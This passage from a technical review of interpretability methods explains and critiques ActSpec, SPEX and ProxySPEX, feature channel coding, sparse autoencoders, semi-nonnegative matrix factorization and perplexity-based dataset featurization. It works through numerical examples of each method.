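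Neurons in an intermediate layer have no position in an image, so Reing and colleagues looked at the size of the groups rather than their content. They varied dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step. As dropout increased, the groups became smaller, and more neurons were redundant with the groups that ActSpec returned. This fits the explanation that a network that can lose any neuron during training does better if it doesn't rely on many neurons at once and has several neurons carrying the same information.

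The two trends may not be independent evidence, though, because ActSpec's filter rejects more neurons when there is more redundancy. This could shrink the groups even if the network's features were spread over as many neurons as before.

### An emotion classifier

The largest network in the paper is a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a collection of sentences with fine-grained emotion labels. Reing and colleagues analysed the block of ordinary neurons that follows the attention step in layer 10. This block produces a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word), so they treated all the tokens of a sentence as one batch and applied every change to all of them. ActSpec returned a concentrated collection of groups with up to four neurons each.

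To test whether these groups matter, they intervened on them in a random sample of 6,400 of the 43,410 training sentences. If a neuron was active, they set it to zero, and if it was inactive, they set it to its mean activation. They report two results:

- In 32.4 per cent of cases, changing at least one of the groups changed the predicted emotion.
- In 0.96 per cent of cases, intervening on individual neurons and intervening on the whole group gave different results.

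The first figure shows that the groups contain neurons the classifier uses. It is weak evidence of distributed coding, because one influential neuron in a group could produce the entire effect. It also needs a baseline, because a sentence counts as changed if any one of several interventions works, and a classifier choosing between closely related emotions may switch easily from one to another. The main text reports no control that applies the same intervention to random groups of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 32.4 per cent is due to ActSpec's choice of neurons.

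The second figure is more relevant to the question, because if a feature depends on the joint state of several neurons, studying them separately should sometimes give the wrong answer. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, or about 61 sentences if each sentence counts as one case. In one of them, a comment about a horror-film podcast, changing neuron 700 alone altered the predicted emotion, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not, with or without also changing neuron 761. Reing and colleagues explain that the changes to 436 and 744 counteract the change to 700, and they call this preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters.

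Even the 0.96 per cent could arise without a distributed code. Suppose the predicted emotion leads the runner-up by 1 point. Changing neuron 700 lowers the lead by 1.5 points, so the prediction changes. Changing neurons 436 and 744 raises the lead by 0.5 points each, so changing all three lowers it by only 0.5 and the prediction stays the same. The single-neuron and group interventions give different results even though each neuron has a fixed effect and the effects add up. A better test would compare the change in the score after a group intervention with the sum of the changes after the single ones. It would rule out this kind of cancellation and detect joint effects too small to alter the predicted class, which the 0.96 per cent leaves out.

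These experiments go some way towards finding features and showing that a network uses them, but not towards naming them. Beyond the input pixels, Reing and colleagues don't describe what a group represents. They also don't compare the groups with the directions that a sparse autoencoder or a probe would find in the same layer, or apply the method to a large language model.

### Interactions among words and attention heads

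Related methods have applied the same Fourier expansion to larger models, using data other than natural activation patterns. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains a language model's output on a single text. Each on/off state records whether a word or sentence is present or replaced by a mask token, and *f* is the output for the masked text. A group with a large coefficient is a set of words or sentences that jointly affect the output. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately assign a positive effect to each of "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair.

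This choice restores the query access that ActSpec lacks, since a researcher can mask any combination of words and run the model. However, most of the masked texts are unlike anything the model would normally read. Kang and colleagues accept the model's outputs on these texts, which ActSpec sets to zero, so their coefficients measure the effects of interventions, while ActSpec's measure associations among observed patterns.

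Like the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, SPEX sorts groups into buckets, but it fixes the buckets in advance:

1. It runs the model on a structured set of 256 masks. The Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, and each group's coefficient contributes to exactly one of them. SPEX does this for three different random arrangements.
2. It repeats each arrangement with shifted masks. A shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words the group contains. If one large coefficient dominates a sum, the sequence of signs identifies its group. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can often identify the group even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
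3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave a different coefficient dominant there, so it tries again until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues chose settings suited to groups of up to about five words. One explanation takes from 16,128 model runs for the shortest texts to 43,008 for texts of one to two thousand words. These runs can all be done in parallel.

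The table compares the faithfulness of SPEX with that of two methods that score each word or sentence separately. Faithfulness is the share of the variation in the model's output under random masking that an explanation predicts.

| Task and model | Units in the text | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
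| DROP (questions about a paragraph), Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DROP, Llama-3.2-3B | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several articles), Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly account for part of the output in these tasks, but the advantage shrinks for long texts. For short texts, a method that fits all pairs can match SPEX. On HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences, the pairwise method scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57. SPEX's explanations are also compact, with an average of 82 coefficients for the longest film reviews, far fewer than the number of words.

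In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, which gives an independent check. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction methods at every number of model runs. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked.

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to an altered trolley problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SPEX found a harmful interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

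Tens of thousands of runs per text take too much computation for large models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold using a pattern in SPEX's results. In a sample of 20 inputs from two tasks, when a group had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one member. ProxySPEX therefore fits an ensemble of small decision trees, which build up large interactions from smaller ones, to the model's outputs on random masks. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked.

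The "and" of two neurons has this hierarchical structure, but a group whose members have no effect on their own does not. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the trees do badly when only groups of five have an effect and their subsets have none. ProxySPEX thus saves effort by assuming a hierarchy that is missing in the cases where ActSpec is most useful.

ProxySPEX also comes closest to ActSpec's original purpose, because Butler and colleagues applied it to parts of a model as well as to its input. They studied the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between positions in a text. For each of three blocks of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), they switched off random subsets of the block's 96 heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads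 to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions.

At every level of pruning tested, the heads that ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO, a regression that ignores interactions. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets, a kind of baseline that the RoBERTa experiment lacks. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the effect in deeper layers. The test covers only one subject, and the random subsets remove about half of the heads in a block on average, so the interactions were measured in a heavily damaged model.

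In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) keep ProxySPEX's trees but replace its Fourier step, which can require exponentially more computation as the trees get deeper. The mathematics is closely related, because one of the quantities they estimate, the Banzhaf interaction of a group of *k* inputs, is the Fourier coefficient multiplied by (−2)^*k*. They object that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees and not of the model, and they add a correction for what the trees miss. Their method had a lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, they recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For groups of three among 96 heads, it would need far more than 96² = 9,216 model runs.

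Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switch off random sets of heads, measure accuracy on a task and fit a regression that treats interactions between heads as noise. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, switching off as few as five of the heads they found reduced performance on the target task by up to 60 per cent and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Estimating the effects of individual heads may therefore be enough to find the most important ones. These heads are not the whole mechanism, though, because the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept them and switched off most of the others.

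None of this work solves the naming problem. A group of words is easier to read than a group of neurons, but it doesn't explain why the words matter together. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts that SPEX predicts model outputs well but describes a "persistent semantic gap" between its interactions and what they mean to a person. It also notes that the human annotations are a flat list, so they can't confirm the logical relationship SPEX reports between the listed items.

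### Reading codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, look for groups of neurons by examining only whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, without running the network. Their hypothesis, feature channel coding, is that a network assigns each feature a particular set of neurons, called its code, and sends every neuron in the set all the inputs needed to compute the feature.

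Suppose a network has to detect when inputs *x*₃ and *x*₆ are both 1. It can connect both inputs to neurons 4 and 10 with a weight of 1, and each neuron computes ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Another feature can use neuron 4 with a different neuron. Neuron 4 is then polysemantic, but the features remain distinguishable as long as their codes, the sets of neurons they use, don't overlap much.

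Adler and colleagues found such codes in small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, that they had trained on logical formulas. For formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or", and for a simple one-dimensional vision task, they could read both the codes and the computation from the weights. The codes appeared much more often than expected by chance and formed gradually during training. When a formula became too complex for all the codes to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks didn't seem to find another solution. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues offer a framework and a few preliminary results.

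Adler and colleagues' account is more complete than ActSpec's where it applies, because it gives the exact function that each group computes. This is easier because their inputs are logical variables with known meanings, unlike the neurons in the middle of a language model. The two methods also look for different kinds of group. Every neuron in a feature channel performs the same calculation, so the neurons switch on and off together when there is little overlap between codes. ActSpec's filter would keep one of these neurons and reject the others as redundant. A feature that Adler and colleagues consider distributed over several neurons could therefore appear in ActSpec's results as a single neuron, unless the researcher also records which neurons the filter rejected.

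## Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorization: features as directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which avoids the search through groups of neurons. Unlike ActSpec, it doesn't require choosing an output, because it is trained only to reconstruct the activation.

Neuroscientists and engineers had described images and signals this way for decades before anyone applied the idea to language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 entries, and the larger ones left room for features in superposition.

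### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE processes an activation *x* in three steps:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score. It subtracts a fixed vector *b* from the activation, multiplies the result by the entry's weights *w*ᵢ and adds a constant *c*ᵢ.
2. A ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The result is the entry's strength, *z*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ). The list of strengths is called the sparse code because most of them should be zero.
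3. The decoder multiplies each strength by the entry's direction *d*ᵢ, which has length 1, and adds everything up: *x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes entries toward zero so that few are used, and the researcher sets its weight λ.

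Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions, as some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder use these directions as its weights, with *b* and the constants set to zero. The activation is (2, 1).

| Entry | Direction | Score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 0 |
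| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1 × (0.8, −0.6) to get (2, 1), which matches the input exactly. Both features involve both neurons, so neither neuron's value alone determines the feature strengths, 2 and 1.

Because there are more entries than neurons, many other codes give the same activation. Strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 0 also work, since entries 1 and 2 partly cancel out, but they raise the penalty from 3λ to 5λ. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally hard in general, and an encoder that computes each strength in one pass only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles an ordinary layer of neurons.

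### From the L1 penalty to TopK

Researchers want to limit the number of active entries, but gradient descent can't minimise that number directly because a tiny change in a strength almost never changes it. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead, which does respond to small changes but penalises strong features more than weak ones. With λ = 0.2, the exact code in the example has a loss of 0.60. Reducing both strengths by 0.1, to 1.9 and 0.9, adds a squared error of 0.02 but lowers the penalty by 0.04, so the loss falls to 0.58. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore systematically underestimates how strongly features are present, which is called shrinkage.

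Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their encoder keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*)), loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Here *W* contains the encoder weights of all the entries. With *k* = 2, the example gives strengths of exactly 2 and 1. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an SAE of this kind with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4.

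A fixed *k* suits some inputs better than others. With *k* = 1, the example would lose entry 3. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) limits the total number of active entries across a batch of activations, so complicated activations can use more entries and simple ones fewer. With an average of 32 active entries, BatchTopK rebuilt activations of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry and leaves scores above it unchanged.

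According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the L1 version mainly as a baseline. Many download a trained SAE instead of training their own. The Gemma Scope collections for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models use JumpReLU, and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B uses TopK. Barez and colleagues warn that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't reliably make the entries more useful. Two training runs on the same data can also produce substantially different dictionaries.

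### Where the names come from

Neither loss refers to meaning, so a trained SAE provides numbered directions and their strengths on any input, but no names. Researchers name directions as they do neurons, from the inputs that activate them most. A person can do this for a few dozen directions, but for thousands or millions researchers use a language model. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) give OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the tokens on which a feature is strongest, with the surrounding words, and ask for the single most obvious connection between them. For features in later layers, they instead calculate which output tokens the direction makes more or less likely and have the language model describe those.

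*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a label describes a set of examples, not a direction. The strongest examples may also not represent the rest. A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still scores highly on a common automated test.

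### Weighted groups of neurons

An SAE's directions can involve every neuron in a layer, which makes it hard to trace a feature back to particular parts of the model. Shafran and colleagues look for directions that involve only a small share of the neurons. They study the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of language models, the blocks of neurons that follow each attention step. Each neuron in an MLP has its own output vector. The MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation, adds the results and passes the sum on to the rest of the model. A weighted group of neurons therefore corresponds to a specific direction in the MLP's output.

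Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF), starts with a table *A* that has a row for each neuron and a column for each token. It looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to *A*:

minimise ‖*A* − *ZY*‖², with every number in *Y* at least zero

Each of the *k* columns of *Z* is a feature, given as a list of weights on the neurons. The table *Y* records how strongly each feature is present at each token. The weights in *Z* can be negative, hence "semi", but the numbers in *Y* can't, so features can only be added to an activation. The algorithm alternates between solving for the best *Z* with *Y* fixed and updating *Y* with *Z* fixed. It updates *Y* by multiplying each number by a non-negative factor that reduces the error. At each step it also keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose MLPs have 14,336 neurons each,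 that leaves about 143 neurons per feature.

SNMF has no encoder, and *Y* directly lists the tokens that gave rise to each feature, so the factorization itself provides the material for a label. The scale is much smaller than that of an SAE, though. Shafran and colleagues used only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts, and extracted 100 to 400 features from each layer. Each layer has far more neurons than that, so SNMF at this size is not meant to list everything a layer represents.

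Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF with public SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, and with SAEs they trained on the same 200 sentences. The SAEs they trained had 100 entries, the same number as SNMF. The first test measured whether a feature responds to its own label. A language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, and the test compared how closely the activations from each set matched the feature's direction. More than three quarters of the SNMF features matched the sentences that fit their label better than the neutral ones. SNMF did about as well as the public SAEs and better than the SAEs trained on the same sentences.

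In the second test, Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the feature's label and how fluent they were. SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The scores were low in absolute terms, with SNMF's average for expression and fluency combined ranging from 0.10 to 0.45 in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

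The comparison probably favors SNMF. Its features came from sentences that each illustrated a clear concept, while the public SAEs were represented by 100 features drawn at random from large dictionaries, some of them presumably obscure. Other SAEs were trained on the same sentences as SNMF, but this is far less data than SAEs normally need, and Shafran and colleagues report that the training was unstable. Barez and colleagues consider SNMF competitive in small-scale tests and note that there are few systematic large-scale comparisons.

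An experiment on the days of the week shows more clearly what weighted groups of neurons can add. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The separation was imperfect, since amplifying Saturday's neurons also raised "Sunday" by 0.7, but the groups show which neurons the days share and which are specific to each day, and a list of separate directions does not.

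### Directions and joint states

SNMF and ActSpec both return groups of neurons, but of nearly opposite kinds. Neurons in an SNMF feature tend to be active together, whereas ActSpec's redundancy filter rejects neurons that are predictable from one another. ActSpec also doesn't weight each neuron in a group, as SNMF does, but assigns one coefficient to the product of the neurons' on/off states. Neither SNMF nor SAE training uses the network's output.

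The exclusive-or of two neurons, which is +1 when exactly one of them is on and −1 otherwise, shows how much this can matter. A direction is a weighted sum of the two neurons' states, with weights *u* and *v*.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Product *x*₁*x*₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | *u* + *v* | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | *u* − *v* | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −*u* + *v* | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −*u* − *v* | −1 |

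The output is always the opposite of the product, so ActSpec would give the pair a coefficient of −1 and every other group zero. No weighted sum can detect the exclusive-or, whatever *u* and *v* are. The sum would have to be above some threshold in the two middle rows and at or below it in the other two. The two middle sums add up to zero, so the threshold would have to be negative. The other two sums also add up to zero, so the same threshold would have to be zero or more, which is impossible.

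An SAE could still rebuild these activations perfectly, for example with one entry for each state of each neuron, but none of those entries would track the output. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that a single entry of any ReLU SAE can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples doesn't touch the smallest convex region around the remaining ones. Here the two regions are the diagonals of a square, which cross in the middle.

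Several entries together can get around the limit. If one entry is active whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is less than 1 and another whenever it is more than −1, both are active only when the neurons differ. Labelling the two entries separately wouldn't reveal this, so a researcher would have to notice that the combination matters. The limit also applies only to this layer. An exclusive-or computed by a later layer may well have its own direction there.

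ActSpec has the opposite weakness. It spreads the "and" of ten neurons over 1,024 groups with tiny coefficients, while a single direction that weights the ten neurons equally detects it, given a suitable threshold.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) offers some indirect evidence of how often real networks depend on products, taken from a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin added a component to an SAE that could use both weighted sums of the entries' strengths and products of pairs. He then replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. Compared with an SAE alone, the weighted sums reduced the shift by 50.9 per cent, the products by 8.6 per cent and both together by 51.9 per cent, so the products added very little to the sums. Because these were products of SAE strengths and not of neurons' on/off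 states, the result doesn't rule out the dependencies that ActSpec looks for, but it gives no reason to think they are common in that layer.

### Splitting, absorption and gaps

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations using few nonzero entries, and giving each concept its own entry does not always achieve the lowest loss.

In feature splitting, a concept that has one entry in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an entry for punctuation marks that breaks up into entries for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one entry responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L".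 They detect such cases by training a classifier on the best entry for a letter and then adding another. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their criterion, which counts a split if the extra entry raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

Splitting is not necessarily an error. Chanin and colleagues note that both halves of a split "L" feature are easy to identify and may be useful separately. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model builds specific concepts out of general ones. When they applied SNMF repeatedly to merge narrow features of Llama-3.1-8B into broader ones, the broad feature also promoted 46 per cent of the tokens that its narrow features promoted most, compared with 5 per cent for random pairings.

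Absorption is more harmful because an entry that looks reliable can fail on particular tokens. In another Gemma Scope SAE, entry 6510 detects tokens starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't respond to the token "short". Chanin and colleagues traced the missing information to entry 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short". Its direction contains a small "starts with S" component, and the entry was about five times as active on "short" as 6510 normally would be, which compensated for the component's small size. Switching off 1085 had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

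The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, both present with strength 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. TopK has no penalty, but merging still frees one of its *k* places. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

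Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates the conditions that favour a related kind of merging, in which several specific concepts collapse into one general direction. Suppose *k* specific concepts are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. If each active entry adds a penalty of λ, separate entries have a total penalty of *k*λ. A single shared entry has a penalty of λ plus a reconstruction error of *k*α². The shared entry therefore gives the lower total when λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1). For two concepts and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5, and it falls towards 0.25 as more concepts are active. In SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, the distance between general and specific directions followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations on held-out data of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11.

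Finally, a dictionary leaves out part of the activation. Claflin's SAE had 50,000 entries and used 1,024 at a time, but explained only 86.4 per cent of the variance. Its errors shifted the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size. Gao and colleagues had earlier replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries. This made its language modelling only as good as that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero.

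A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily capture the missing features, because some entries stop responding to anything during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of entries die this way without countermeasures, and 7 per cent died in their largest SAE even with countermeasures. These figures don't identify which features are missing. A researcher who finds no entry for a concept can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the network doesn't represent it or the SAE missed it.

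## How dataset featurization chooses descriptions of a set of texts

Dataset featurization takes a set of texts, such as 500 product reviews, and produces an ordered list of short sentences, with a record of which sentences are true of which texts. The method starts with words, whereas researchers using a sparse autoencoder get directions first and then look for words that fit them.

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already used true-or-false sentences in this way. It calls them predicates and also uses a language model as the judge. Finding a good set of predicates is hard because gradient descent, which improves a neural network by making small changes to its weights, can't make a small change to a sentence. Bravansky and colleagues therefore have one language model write a large pool of candidates, and they select the ones that most help another language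 model predict the texts.

### From texts to candidate sentences

For a set of 500 texts, the pipeline builds its pool in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives one text along with five random others and lists five features that distinguish it from them, each in ten words or fewer. Repeating this for every text gives 2,500 proposals.
2. An embedding model turns each proposal into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the proposals into 500 clusters, one for each text in the set, and the pipeline keeps one random proposal from each cluster.
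3. GPT-4o marks each of the 500 remaining sentences as true or false of each text, ten sentences at a time. The pipeline then drops any sentence that is true of fewer than 5 per cent of the texts, which here means fewer than 25.

The comparison in step 1 steers GPT-4o towards properties that vary within the dataset. Given a single review, it might propose "is written in English", which is probably true of all the others too. The prompt also lists structure, tone, length and vocabulary as things to look at, so the proposals aren't limited to topics.

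However, the comparison also affects the wording. The prompt tells GPT-4o not to mention the other texts, but some sentences still make sense only in comparison with them. When Bravansky and colleagues ran the pipeline on responses that people had preferred, the final lists included "is longer and more detailed" and "has a more inquisitive tone". In step 3, GPT-4o is given only one text and must decide whether it is "longer" without knowing what to compare it with.

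Choosing at random within a cluster takes little compute, but the description it keeps may be too specific. Suppose a cluster contains "discusses football" and "discusses a cup final lost on penalties". If the pipeline keeps the second, the 5 per cent rule will probably remove it, and football may disappear from the pool even if a fifth of the texts are about it.

### Perplexity as the measure of a description

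A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well it predicts the text. For a text *x* with *T* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(token | everything before it)), where the sum runs over the tokens of *x*.

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Useful information in the prompt lowers perplexity. For example, a match report is easier to predict when the prompt includes the description "the text is about football".

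The pipeline tests a set of sentences φ by placing those that are true of a text, written φ(*x*), in the prompt before it. It then averages the perplexities of all *N* texts in the dataset *D*:

PPL(*D* | φ) = (1/*N*) · Σ PPL(*x* | φ(*x*)), where the sum runs over the texts in *D*.

The aim is to minimize this average. Bravansky and colleagues call this reconstruction, although the scoring model, usually Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only assigns probabilities to the words already in the texts, and no model rewrites them.

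Dataset featurization averages perplexity over texts rather than over all tokens, so that long texts don't count for more than short ones. Texts that are hard to predict still count for more. Lowering one text's perplexity from 60 to 50 lowers the sum by 10, while lowering another's from 12 to 6 lowers it by only 6, even though the second change halves the model's uncertainty.

In long texts, the measure also favours sentences that keep helping beyond the opening. The scoring model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a sentence such as "is written in French" helps with the first few words and then adds almost nothing, because those words already show the language. Suppose a sentence raises the log-probability of a text by 6 in total, all of it in the opening words. The text's perplexity falls from 20 to 14.8 if it has 20 tokens, but only to 19.4 if it has 200.

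### Choosing sentences one at a time

Once the pool is ready, the pipeline starts with an empty list. In each round it calculates the mean perplexity with each remaining candidate added in turn, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest mean. It stops when the list reaches a chosen length or when no candidate lowers the mean.

To see the effect of measuring each candidate against the sentences already on the list, suppose four texts each have a perplexity of 20. Sentences A and B are near-duplicates and true of texts 1 and 2, and sentence C is true of text 3.

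| Sentences on the list | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 13 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 16.5 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 17.5 |
| A and B | 11.5 | 11.5 | 20 | 20 | 15.75 |
| A and C | 12 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 13.5 |
| A, B and C | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10 | 20 | 13.25 |

The pipeline chooses A first. B is better than C on its own, so a method that ranked the candidates separately would choose B next. But once A is on the list, adding B would lower the mean less than adding C, so the pipeline chooses C. ActSpec needs a separate filter to reject redundant neurons, whereas this pipeline ranks redundant sentences low because they lower the mean only slightly. It can still add them later. In the third round, B lowers the mean from 13.5 to 13.25, so the pipeline adds it unless the list is already full.

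The paper's pseudocode (Algorithm 1) reverses this comparison. It calculates the perplexity for each candidate and keeps the larger value, although Bravansky and colleagues say they want to minimise perplexity. In the example, following the pseudocode literally would produce an empty list, because none of A, B and C raises the mean above 20. The comparison would be correct for log-probability, where higher is better, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

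Choosing the best candidate in each round is a greedy strategy, and it doesn't always find the best set. Take four new texts at perplexity 20 and a list with room for two sentences:

- D lowers texts 2 and 3 to 10, for a mean of 15.
- E lowers texts 1 and 2 to 11, for a mean of 15.5.
- F lowers texts 3 and 4 to 11, also for a mean of 15.5.

The pipeline chooses D. If E then helps only with text 1, which D doesn't cover, D and E together give a mean of 12.75, and D and F do no better. E and F together would have given 11, but the pipeline can't switch to that pair because it never removes a sentence. It also misses any two sentences that help only in combination, because neither lowers the mean when tried alone.

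A commenter on *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, an online post about a similar method, had mentored work on Bravansky and colleagues' project and describes its objective as "kind of a natural language PCA". Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises numerical data with a series of directions, each of which captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Dataset featurization also chooses its sentences one at a time. PCA loses nothing by working this way, because its best ten directions always include its best nine, but the best ten sentences may not include the best nine, as D shows.

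Zhong and colleagues use a procedure that can undo early choices. They temporarily replace each predicate with a direction in the space of text embeddings, which gradient descent can adjust. To turn a direction back into words, they sort sample texts from the worst match to the best and ask a language model what the texts near the end have in common. They then repeatedly find the predicate whose removal would do the least harm and search for a better one while keeping the others fixed. This search can still get stuck because it replaces only one predicate at a time. Starting from D and E, it would try to replace E, because removing E raises the mean to 15 and removing D raises it to 15.5. With D still in place, F does no better than E, so the search wouldn't reach the pair E and F.

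### How many scores the search needs

With 500 texts, 500 candidates and 50 rounds, the search computes at most 500 × 500 × 50 = 12.5 million scores, each the perplexity of one text with one prompt. The actual number is slightly lower because each round leaves one fewer candidate, and the 5 per cent rule has usually removed some beforehand. Testing every possible set of 50 candidates would be infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10⁶⁹ such sets.

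Caching saves much more, because a candidate that is false of a text doesn't appear in that text's prompt, so the text keeps its old perplexity. If the average candidate is true of a tenth of the texts, the number of new scores falls to about 1.2 million. An implementation could save still more by reusing scores from earlier rounds. In the first example, the pipeline computed in round one that C lowers the perplexity of text 3 to 10. That score still holds after A is added to the list, because A is false of text 3.

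The earlier steps need far fewer model calls, but each call uses a larger model. They use 500 GPT-4o prompts to propose the features and up to 25,000 to judge them.

### Where the design breaks down

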